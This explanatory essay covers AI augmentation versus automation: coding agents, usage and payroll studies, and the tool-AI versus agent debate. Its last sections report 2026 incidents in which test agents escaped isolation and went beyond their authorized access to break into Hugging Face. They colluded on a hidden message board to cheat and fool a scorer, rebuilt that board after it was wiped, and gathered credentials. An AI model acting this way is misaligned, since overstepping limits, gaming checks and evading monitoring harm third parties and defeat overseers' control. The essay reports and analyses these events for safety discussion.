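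The steps that don't speed up limit the pace of the whole project, which helps explain the gap between these numbers. If writing code takes half of a project's time, making it instantaneous only doubles the pace. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become one of its bottlenecks. METR found that its researchers used Claude mainly as an assistant, so most of the acceleration it measured came from what Markoff would call augmentation. Augmentation was bringing more capable AI closer, as Vinge had expected.

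### Who chooses the mode

Markoff's design claim is harder to apply to programming tools, because the same product can keep the programmer involved in the work or leave them out of it. Cursor has autocomplete, a chat window and an agent. Claude Code can ask before it changes anything or, if the user allows it, make changes without asking. A programmer can write one difficult function by hand and delegate the next, so the designer hasn't decided whether the programmer does the work in either case.

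Designers still have a lot of influence. They decide which modes exist, which one is the default, how clearly the program shows its changes and how easily a user can reverse them. They are responsible for whether a person can stay involved, even if they can't make anyone do so.

Employers also influence the choice. He and colleagues note that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. The company they studied set a target for how many changes engineers merged. As a result, people played a smaller part in reviewing the code, without anyone having to design a coding tool that excluded reviewers. Toward the end of the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically.

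The user's choice is also not entirely free. An engineer who reads every line will look slow beside colleagues who don't. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that one Anthropic employee described constant pressure to move fast and to use Claude for every task. Only a weaker form of the design claim is true of these tools. Designers set the options, employers set the incentives, and users then decide many times a day.

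### Supervising agents as augmentation

There is a good argument that someone who directs agents is still augmented. Engelbart expected machines to carry out steps by themselves while a person organized the work and made the key decisions. An engineer who runs five agents works the same way, but delegates bigger steps. Similarly, few people would say that bricklayers replace architects by laying the bricks.

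Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) supports this view with an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, the person made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. So expertise still mattered, which suggests that people were contributing to the work.

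People also remain busy. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which covers an Anthropic report on its own workforce, says that agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. In an earlier staff survey, most Anthropic employees said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

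Supervising a coding agent is easier than supervising a self-driving car. A driver may have a few seconds to react, whereas a reviewer can take an hour, run tests and reject the change before it affects anyone. If a mistake gets through, the team can usually restore the previous version. This is one reason programmers could delegate so much so early. But they have too much to review, and the problem gets worse as the agents improve. One engineer, quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention."

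Supervisors also have to understand what they approve. One Anthropic employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Another had not written any code for about five months. Carr's worry about pilots applies here, since people learn to judge code largely by writing it. If agents do the simple tasks that beginners used to practice on, it is unclear how the next generation of reviewers will learn.

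Agents may also take over the supervisory work that people still do. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents tried to get a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weaker model's results and the best the stronger model could achieve. The agents closed 97 percent of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. People chose the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed all the experiments. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

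Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. A Claude judge compared the researcher's choice with a model's suggestion at 129 moments when the researcher had gone off course, and it rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64 percent of the time. That selection of moments favors the model. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20 percent of the time. People still contributed a good deal of judgment in early 2026, although the models were catching up in the cases people found harder.

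Whether supervision counts as augmentation therefore depends on what the supervisor does. A programmer who sets the goal, reads the changes and sends back the bad ones can follow the important choices and alter them before they take effect, but one who approves changes unread is in charge only in name. A study by He and colleagues found that almost a third of pull requests at one company had no human reviewer except, at best, the developer who submitted them.

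## Augmentation and automation in usage records and payrolls

Software records show how the division of work changed in one occupation. Other researchers have tried to measure augmentation and automation across many occupations by classifying conversations with AI, tracking payrolls and asking workers what they want. Their results relate mostly to the outcome claim, that choosing augmentation keeps people employed and in control.

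### How Anthropic classifies conversations

For the Anthropic Economic Index, which began in early 2025, Anthropic samples conversations with Claude and has Claude match each one to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do. Claude also assigns each conversation to one of five interaction patterns, which Anthropic (2026) groups into automation and augmentation.

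Two patterns count as automation:

- **Directive:** the user hands over a task, such as translating a document, and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth.
- **Feedback loop:** Claude does the task and the user reports back on the result, for example by asking for a more casual version of an email.

Three count as augmentation:

- **Task iteration:** the user and Claude refine a piece of work together.
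- **Learning:** the user asks Claude to explain something.
- **Validation:** the user asks Claude to check work the user has already done.

This is close to Markoff's question of whether a person still does the work, but the two groups are hard to tell apart. A request for three changes to an email could be classified as a feedback loop or as task iteration, depending on how much of the thinking Claude attributes to the person.

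On Claude.ai, the version for individual users, augmentation has usually been slightly more common than automation. The shares below come from Anthropic (2026) or are calculated from the changes it reports. The remaining conversations fit neither group.

| Date of conversations | Augmentation | Automation | Directive pattern alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
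| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

By February 2026 augmentation had reached 53 percent, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory of earlier conversations, may have encouraged people to collaborate more after August. But automation was still more common in November than in January, and Anthropic thinks the underlying trend is toward more automation.

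Businesses that connect their own software to Claude use it very differently. Their programs send requests through an application programming interface (API), without anyone typing them. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classified 77 percent of business API use as automation.

Automation still dominated API use in November 2025 but fell sharply by February 2026. Augmentation through the API rose only slightly over the same months, so more of the traffic must have fit neither category. PPC Land attributes the drop in automation to a shift in how workflows are classified, so it may have little to do with people taking work back from AI. Claude Code, which had grown to a large share of the traffic, also splits each job into many small requests that are hard to interpret separately.

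Coding was also moving from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude does more of it unaided. Augmentation's share of Claude.ai use can therefore rise even while people delegate more work overall.

### What the conversations leave out

The Index records what happens in a conversation but not what the person does afterward. Someone who gets a market analysis from a single prompt might spend the afternoon checking and rewriting it, or might send it to a client unread. Either way, the conversation counts as directive. A shop owner who asks Claude questions about tax is learning, which counts as augmentation, but may then decide not to hire an accountant.

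Long agent sessions make the classification harder still. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. It also rates how much Claude decides for itself in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Sessions in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more of the work on the same kinds of task.

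Among sessions that produced a blog post, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. A gap in autonomy remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. The product therefore seems to affect how much people delegate, which is good evidence for the design claim. However, people who want to delegate may also choose Claude Code.

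More delegation does not seem to make users pessimistic. Anthropic linked a survey of about 9,700 users to their sessions and found that those with the most automated use were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and sense of meaning. They also reported learning as much as everyone else. But the respondents were regular Claude users judging themselves, and only 12 percent were women. Respondents were more worried about other people's jobs than their own, and more than a third saw a greater than 60 percent chance that a junior colleague would lose their job within a year.

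### Young workers in the payroll data

Payroll records can show whether those junior colleagues are losing out. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used anonymized records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American companies. Their sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They divided employees into six age groups, from 22–25 to 50 and over, and occupations into five equal groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

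Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations now had 89 and the others 110, so the researchers say that young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others.

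Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10 percent. The researchers also did not find widespread job losses. Companies mostly hired fewer young people for exposed jobs rather than dismissing those they already employed.

The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a 13 percent decline. That figure came from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so comparing it with the 19 percent figure exaggerates how much the gap widened. By the simpler measure the researchers now prefer, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025.

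### Whether the losses follow automation

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used the Anthropic Economic Index to test whether the way people use AI in an occupation matters for young people's employment. It fell in the occupations with the most automated use, but in those with the most augmented use it grew about as fast as in any other occupations.

Occupations with a lot of automation often also have a lot of augmentation, so the researchers also estimated the effects of automation, augmentation and total usage together. Each additional standard deviation of automation was associated with employment growth that was about 10 percentage points lower among 22- to 25-year-olds, about 4 points lower at ages 26–30 and less than 1 point lower above age 40. Augmentation made no clear difference for young workers, but each additional standard deviation was associated with about 2 points more growth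 among workers aged 41–49.

The losses therefore fall where AI automates tasks, which gives the outcome claim some support. But where AI augments work, employment mostly stayed stable for young workers and grew slightly for older ones. The researchers suggest that AI replaces knowledge learned from books and courses, which is most of what a new graduate has, and complements knowledge gained from practice.

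The test also shares the Index's limitations. Its main results use conversations from the consumer product in early 2025, and the Index assigns each conversation to an occupation by its task, without knowing the user's job. For example, a dentist who builds a website with Claude adds to the figures for web developers.

### Other explanations for the gap

Two other possible causes explain little of the gap. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, but the gap persists when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations. Interest rates began to rise eight months before ChatGPT appeared, but adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates hardly changes the gap.

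Remote work is a more serious rival explanation. Beginners may learn less when their colleagues are at home, so companies that went remote may have less reason to hire them, and many jobs exposed to AI are easy to do remotely. In a 2026 study of online professional profiles and job postings, Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link with AI. But using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work only reduced the payroll researchers' estimate for the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with the least exposed fifth, from 18 to 15 percentage points. The pattern also appeared in jobs that people can't do from home. The two studies use different data, and the disagreement is unresolved.

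Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation made more difference, reducing the 18-point estimate to 9 and leaving it only marginally significant. This could mean that something else was hurting young graduates, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic. But if AI is good at what colleges teach, the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect.

Exposed occupations were also on a different path before ChatGPT. They did better than others early in the pandemic and then lost that advantage. The gap was back at its earlier level by late 2022, so a return to normal should have ended then, but the decline continued for more than three years.

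The hardest problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13 points in the ADP sample, but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The 2-point gap is within that survey's margin of error. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so its figures aren't nationally representative.

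Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that none of the rival explanations predicts losses concentrated among young people and in automated work. This is their best argument that AI was involved, but they do not claim to have shown that it caused the decline.

Some employers' accounts fit the payroll pattern. In interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) found few layoffs but reduced hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions fell as a share of the company's technical hiring, while the code produced, sales closed and contracts processed per employee rose. This is Markoff's paradox inside one company, with the tools augmenting existing staff while fewer beginners are hired. Both reports come from a company that sells the tools, and neither covers typical employers.

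### What workers want

Usage and payroll data show what companies and users do with AI, which may not be what workers would choose. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025 about 844 tasks from O*NET. They also asked 52 AI experts what the agents of the time could do. Both groups used a five-level Human Agency Scale:

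| Level | Part the person plays |
|---|---|
| H1 | None; the agent handles the task alone |
| H2 | Minimal input improves the agent's work |
| H3 | Equal partner, and the pair outperforms either alone |
| H4 | The agent needs the person's input to succeed |
| H5 | The agent cannot function without continuous involvement |

Shao and colleagues treat H1 and H2 as automation and the other three as augmentation.

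Workers were fairly open to automation. For 46 percent of tasks, their average desire to have AI do the whole task was above the midpoint of a five-point scale, even after the survey had prompted them to consider job security and enjoyment. But only 7 percent of tasks averaged 4 or more. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. Among the 28 percent of workers who expressed worries or negative feelings about using AI, more cited distrust of its accuracy than fear of losing their jobs.

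In 45 percent of occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. They generally wanted more human involvement than the experts thought the tasks required. Shao and colleagues expect this gap to cause friction as agents improve. That seems likely, because the experts were judging the much weaker agents of early 2025.

The survey measures these wishes imperfectly. It measured the level workers desired by asking how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is more about the task than about what they want. The definition of H3 also assumes that a partnership beats either partner alone. The MIT review of human-AI experiments found that this was usually false when the AI was better than the human.

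The researchers matched companies backed by the startup investor Y Combinator to the tasks their products address. About 41 percent of the matches involved tasks that workers had little desire to automate. This supports Markoff's view that people choose what to automate, but the people choosing usually aren't the workers who do those tasks.

### The Turing trap

Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who worked on both the payroll study and the audit, had already explained why he thought the choice mattered in his 2022 *Daedalus* essay, *The Turing Trap*. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. Brynjolfsson argued that machines designed to imitate people become substitutes for them. Employers who can replace workers have less reason to share profits with them, so wealth moves to whoever controls the machines. Political influence tends to follow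 wealth, and people who have lost both are trapped because they can no longer change the arrangement.

He thought augmentation spreads power more widely because a company that still needs its workers has to bargain with them. He also thought it could create more value, since machines that imitate people are limited to what people can already do. He did not oppose all automation, but thought that engineers, executives and governments had too many incentives to favor it. For example, the United States taxes income from work more heavily than income from capital.

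Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, replied in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that automating one person's task can augment someone else. They argue that the effect on inequality depends on whose tasks a machine takes over, and that a machine built to imitate an expert could help many people who lack that expertise.

Suppose Ann has spent three years memorizing London's streets and earns £30 an hour as a taxi driver. Ben drives just as well but doesn't know the city, so he earns £14 an hour in a warehouse. Navigation software then automates route-finding. Ben and others like him can now carry passengers, fares fall, and every driver earns £20 an hour. Ann loses £10 an hour because her knowledge of the streets is no longer scarce, while Ben gains £6 because the software supplies the knowledge he lacked. If two people like Ben become drivers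 for every Ann, the total gain exceeds the total loss among drivers, and inequality falls.

The example turns out differently if the machine takes over the less experienced person's tasks. Suppose a senior lawyer pays a junior to draft routine contracts. Software that writes the drafts lets the senior lawyer serve more clients without hiring another junior. The software still automates one worker's tasks and augments the other worker, but now the better-paid one gains.

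The payroll results resemble the law firm example more than the taxi example, since the losses fall on beginners and the small gains go to experienced workers. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb are right that the same technology can automate one person's work and augment another's, but in the first years of generative AI this may have widened the gap between workers. Pay has changed less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between more and less exposed jobs, though their data exclude bonuses and stock.

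The reply also does not refute much of Brynjolfsson's argument about power. Ben earns more than before, but anyone with a license and a phone can now replace him, so he has little leverage over the company whose app sends him passengers. If that company later buys self-driving cars, he will lose the job that the first round of automation gave him.

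## The proposal to build tools instead of agents, and the agent incidents of 2026

Researchers worried about superintelligence had their own version of the AI–IA split, which technology journalists of the 2010s mostly did not cover. The researchers argued on blogs and in technical reports about whether a very capable AI system would be safe if it only gave advice and left people to act on it. Supporters of this idea called such a system tool AI, in contrast to an agent, which would carry out its plans itself. By 2026 the leading companies had mostly built agents, and some had broken into computers they had not been asked to access.

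### Karnofsky's proposal

Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints that argument. The institute hoped to make a superintelligent agent safe by giving it the right goals. Karnofsky asked why the system needed goals at all, since most software works without them. Google Maps, for example, scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can change the settings, choose another route or ignore the advice. The program isn't designed to get the user to go anywhere, so tricking the user would serve no purpose.

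In Karnofsky's description, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then explains the result to a person, along with the action's probable effects and the alternatives, while an agent performs the action. If programmers write the calculation as a separate step, they can have the program report the best action instead of performing it. Karnofsky thought this was possible with nearly all software, and he listed Siri and Watson among his examples. Watson acted as an agent on *Jeopardy!*, but IBM could have had it display its top answers and their scores instead.

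Tool AI is close to intelligence augmentation, but a system can be one without being the other. In the warehouse Markoff visited, a computer gave workers instructions through headphones, and the workers did all the fetching. The computer would count as a tool because it did not act, but it directed the workers. The two ideas differ because Karnofsky was concerned with who carries out a plan, and Engelbart with who makes it.

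One objection was that a tool would have to act to gather data. Karnofsky answered that the tool could recommend what to collect, and that people could let it skip particular reviews once experience showed they weren't needed. This is sensible, but it is also roughly how programming assistants became agents, as programmers who had approved many good changes let the software make the next ones without asking.

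Another objection was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky replied that anyone reckless enough to do this would also ignore the institute's advice about safe goals. He concluded that security measures were needed to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He may be right, but his conclusion implies that tool AI is safe only if somebody can stop everyone else from building agents.

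### Why advice might not be safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied the same year that a system that only makes suggestions is easy to describe in English but hard to specify in a program. A driver can judge a suggested route, but people won't be able to judge the proposals of a system that is better than they are at medicine or engineering. If it proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, nobody can confirm that the protein would work by reading the sequence. Users would have to trust the answer without checking it or give up the advice they built the system to get.

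Programmers could make the system favor plans that people understand, but then it would be choosing explanations for their effect on the user. If it scored plans only by their results, a false explanation might score best because it got the user to act as the system had calculated. Yudkowsky did not deny that a tool might be somewhat safer than an agent, but he thought making either one safe would take much the same expertise.

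He also disputed that software normally works by giving advice. A computer moves data in memory without a person approving each move, and a trading program places orders in microseconds without waiting for a person to approve them. Programmers have software ask for human advice when it is worth the delay, and often it isn't.

Yudkowsky's point about checking is strong for plans that people must trust completely, but many answers are much easier to check than to find. Researchers can test a new drug in trials without understanding how a program came up with it.

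Bostrom took up the proposal in *Superintelligence*, where he also discussed oracles, systems whose only goal is to answer questions. Gwern Branwen lists Bostrom's concerns about oracles in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An oracle might steer its users toward easier questions, or simplify the world to make it more predictable. Even an oracle that worked perfectly would give its owner enormous power, which the owner could misuse.

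Bostrom objected to tools because a powerful search can find solutions its programmers did not imagine. He described an experiment in which researchers had a program evolve a circuit to produce a regular oscillating signal. The resulting circuit looked as though it shouldn't work, but it was a crude radio receiver picking up signals from nearby computers. Nobody would call that program an agent, but it met the stated requirement in a way its designers had not intended. A far more capable search could do the same with a plan that affected people. Bostrom therefore thought it might be better to build an agent deliberately than to get agent-like behavior by accident.

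### Gwern's argument that agents will win

Gwern argues, on grounds of both economics and intelligence, that tools will lose to agents even if the tools are safer.

The economic part starts with the delay that a person adds. As with code review at Anthropic, the step that doesn't speed up comes to limit the whole process, which engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose an AI system needs nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person needs one minute to check it. The person hardly matters at first. But if engineers make the system ten times faster, and then ten times faster again, the check becomes most of the work:

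| AI's time | Person's time | Person's share of the total | Speedup from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 1 minute | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 54 seconds | 1 minute | 53% | 2.1 times |
| 5.4 seconds | 1 minute | 92% | 12 times |

Every improvement in the AI therefore makes it more tempting to remove the person. The company might do so even if the AI made somewhat worse decisions alone, because it could make 12 times as many.

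Human checks also become less valuable as people get out of practice, which was Carr's worry about pilots. Gwern adds that the US Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones, and he saw signs that the pilots it had were starting to approve the drones' decisions without really checking them.

Finally, people usually want a result rather than advice about how to get it. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, but Gwern writes that people don't want directions from it so much as to be at their destination without driving. Google's sister company Waymo now sells driverless rides.

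The second part of Gwern's argument, which he considers more important, is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because choosing their actions helps them learn. Suppose a program has to find the temperature at which a material cracks, to the nearest degree, between 0 and 1,000. If it can learn only from tests at random temperatures, it will need about 1,000 tests. If it can choose each temperature, it can start at 500 degrees and halve the remaining range each time. Ten tests are enough, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves less than one degree.

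A program gains the same advantage when it chooses which part of an image to examine closely, how long to work on a hard problem or which examples to study next. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in people's games. It surpassed people only after it began playing against itself and learning from positions that had never come up in human games.

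Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can do anything a tool can do, and it can also act when acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also compares only how well the systems perform, not how much damage each does when it is wrong.

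The economic argument is the more convincing of the two. The argument about intelligence uses "action" so broadly that it covers both choosing a training example and sending a drone. A system could choose its own practice games without access to anything outside its own computer, and Karnofsky could accept that as a tool. Language models have also learned a great deal from text they did not select. But companies then made them much better at programming and other long tasks by letting them act and rewarding success, as Gwern would have expected. He has noted that GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents after learning only to predict text, so a system that begins as a tool may not be hard to turn into an agent.

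### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed that advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a bounded task such as translating languages or designing circuits. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could. Drexler disagreed that progress leads to a single superintelligent agent, and saw agents as one kind of product among many rather than the source of progress.

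A system can be very capable and still be limited to one task. A machine translator far better than any person would need to know a great deal about the world, but it would only translate. Drexler made the same point about goals using Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which implies that even a very intelligent system could have a small goal that ends in an hour and uses few resources. A system with such a goal would gain little by seizing power or preserving itself.

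Drexler also had a partial answer to Gwern's argument about speed. He distinguished tactical tasks, where a delay may do harm, from strategic decisions, where leaders usually have time to consider several options. Competition might push people out of tactical tasks without giving them much reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. He thought AI research could also speed up with people guiding and monitoring it from outside instead of taking part in every step.

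So far this describes AI companies fairly well, since people still supervise the research and set its priorities. But Drexler expected specialized systems, and the same language model can now translate, write code and run errands. In 2023 he acknowledged that such models had weakened part of his case and made general agents easier to build than he had thought. He had already warned in his 2019 report that AI services could help bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to develop.

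### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio revived the idea of a non-agentic system after companies had begun to sell agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version called Scientist AI, which would be trained to explain what it observes instead of to imitate or please people. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. If the evidence supported several explanations, the system should report its uncertainty instead of committing to one.

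Bengio and colleagues take Yudkowsky's concern about influence seriously. A prediction about an election could change the result, so a system that gained from being right might learn to make self-fulfilling predictions. To prevent this, they would have the system predict what would happen if it did not exist or had no effect. They also want a training objective with a single best solution, so that more computing power would bring the system closer to the right probabilities.

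Scientist AI would have three main uses. It could help human scientists, which is augmentation in Markoff's sense. It could help researchers work out how to build more capable systems safely. It could also act as a guardrail, estimating how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

The guardrail is the most practical part of the proposal because it doesn't depend on everyone giving up agents. A program can also check actions much faster than a person can, which removes the delay Gwern describes. However, someone still has to decide how much risk to accept. If the limit is one chance in 100,000 per action, a million actions could cause up to ten harmful events on average, even if every estimate is correct.

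Bengio and colleagues set out a research plan that is persuasive in places, but it doesn't show that such a system would match agents at finding things out. Gwern would dispute their argument that a system can design good experiments without pursuing goals.

### What the companies built

Dario Amodei described the opposite ambition in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", which takes its title from the same poem as Markoff's book. He thought that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026. Besides answering questions, it could take on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and do them by itself "in the way a smart employee would", asking for clarification when necessary. Amodei used the title without Markoff's irony, to describe machines that might help end disease and poverty.

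Amodei's comparison leaves people as managers. Whether they are augmented depends, as with programmers, on how well they understand what they approve.

Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI, and for a while this seemed right. In 2022, ChatGPT answered questions and left its users to act. He was also right that the decision to act can be a separate step, since coding agents can ask for permission before they change anything. But users often turn these requests off, for the reasons Gwern gave in 2016. The growth of coding agents is good evidence for Gwern's economic argument, but it doesn't settle which kind of system is safer, and Gwern never claimed that agents were.

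### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

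METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board between July 7 and 13 to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

The test seems to have provoked much of this. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up. Most of them had already got the right answer by cheating, but they had read that the scorer would also check how they got it. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they got their answers,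 so the break-in did not improve their results.

Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. OpenAI's fuller account, published a month later, makes this hard to accept. The agents' written reasoning includes a remark that attacking another company was "potentially outside intended scope". One agent concluded that it should not harm real systems without authorization and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Fortune was right that the agents showed no malice. Greenblatt also found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they often tried to hide their cheating from the scorer.

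OpenAI had earlier chances to prevent the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchange messages and reach the internet. But the people who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not understand how serious this was. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI connected its agents to it four days later.

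METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its planned remedies would work. The public depends mostly on OpenAI for an explanation of the causes. The company says that its training had rewarded increasingly complex forms of cheating, and that training in which other agents were allowed to cooperate probably taught agents to communicate without permission. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations that trace an agent's misbehavior to particular training runs. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

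### Other breaches and the calls to slow down

Anthropic, like OpenAI, had this problem. Its models breached three organizations during badly configured security tests, according to a company disclosure that Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July.

OpenAI delayed some of its largest training runs after the July incident and tightened its controls. In late September it announced a broader pause, which the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India linked to further cases of agents going beyond what OpenAI had allowed. The pause also covered the use of software tools by its most capable models. This restriction resembles Karnofsky's proposal, since access to tools is a large part of what turns a model that gives advice into an agent. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorized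 scope in tests.

Amodei published another essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in September. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. None of these steps would replace agents with tools. Amodei still wanted companies to build roughly the kind of system he had described in 2024, but more slowly and with more supervision.

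### Delegated systems that exceeded their scope

In the July break-in, the agents went past the limits OpenAI had set on how they could do the tasks it delegated to them. The incident fits neither of the fears that Markoff wrote about most in the 2010s. The agents did not take anyone's job, and their behavior can be explained without assuming they were self-aware.

This complicates Markoff's design claim. OpenAI had decided that the agents should work alone and offline but could not enforce that decision, so the harm did not come from designers' indifference to keeping control. This is closer to Bostrom's concern than to Markoff's. But people at OpenAI also chose the training methods, ran the test with reduced safeguards and restarted it after an earlier security problem. The choices that mattered most were about training, security and supervision, which the choice between AI and IA does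 not cover.

A tool would probably not have caused this incident. If a person had needed to approve each step, they would presumably have refused the first attempt to enter another company's servers. But approving the steps of 1,200 agents for days would take a large staff, and the test was meant to show what agents could do unaided. OpenAI's answer is stronger isolation and much more automated monitoring, because it wants safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". This supports Gwern's view that people are too slow to check everything. It also resembles Bengio's guardrail, though OpenAI's monitors are ordinary models rather than the kind of system he wants to build.

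The incident is also a warning for Drexler's approach. Each agent had a bounded task, but the agents pooled their work, and some abandoned their own tasks to help the group. Drexler argued that people can easily prevent AI systems from colluding by giving them different abilities and roles and no shared memory. Those conditions did not hold here, because most of the agents were copies of one model and had found a place to leave each other messages. When OpenAI's security work wiped this message board in early July, the agents rebuilt it within days. The break-in doesn't refute Drexler's argument, but it shows how much his approach depends on keeping those conditions in place.

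All this is arguably the loss of control that earlier critics warned about. Wiener wrote in 1960 that people might be unable to intervene in time if a fast machine was pursuing the wrong purpose. Markoff said in 2016 that autonomous machines deserved attention whether or not they were self-aware. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. CyberScoop (2026) reports that OpenAI considered it as much a failure of alignment (getting a system to behave as its developers intend) as of security.

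The agents' behavior also resembles what Bostrom predicted. Their final goal was only to pass a test, but some began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group later, even when this did not help with their own task.

In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of autonomy. A system at the first level pursues objectives that people set, one at the second adapts to changes around it, and one at the third develops its own objectives. They oppose the third level without responsible human oversight. The July agents started at the first level and had partly reached the third by the time they were adopting goals from each other, although nobody had designed them to do so.

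On this evidence, "loss of control" fairly describes what happened in July 2026, as long as it doesn't imply that the loss was permanent. The agents often interfered with each other, and OpenAI began shutting down the test as soon as it noticed them in its own systems. But it didn't notice them until July 19, more than a week after they had started and after Hugging Face had reported the break-in.
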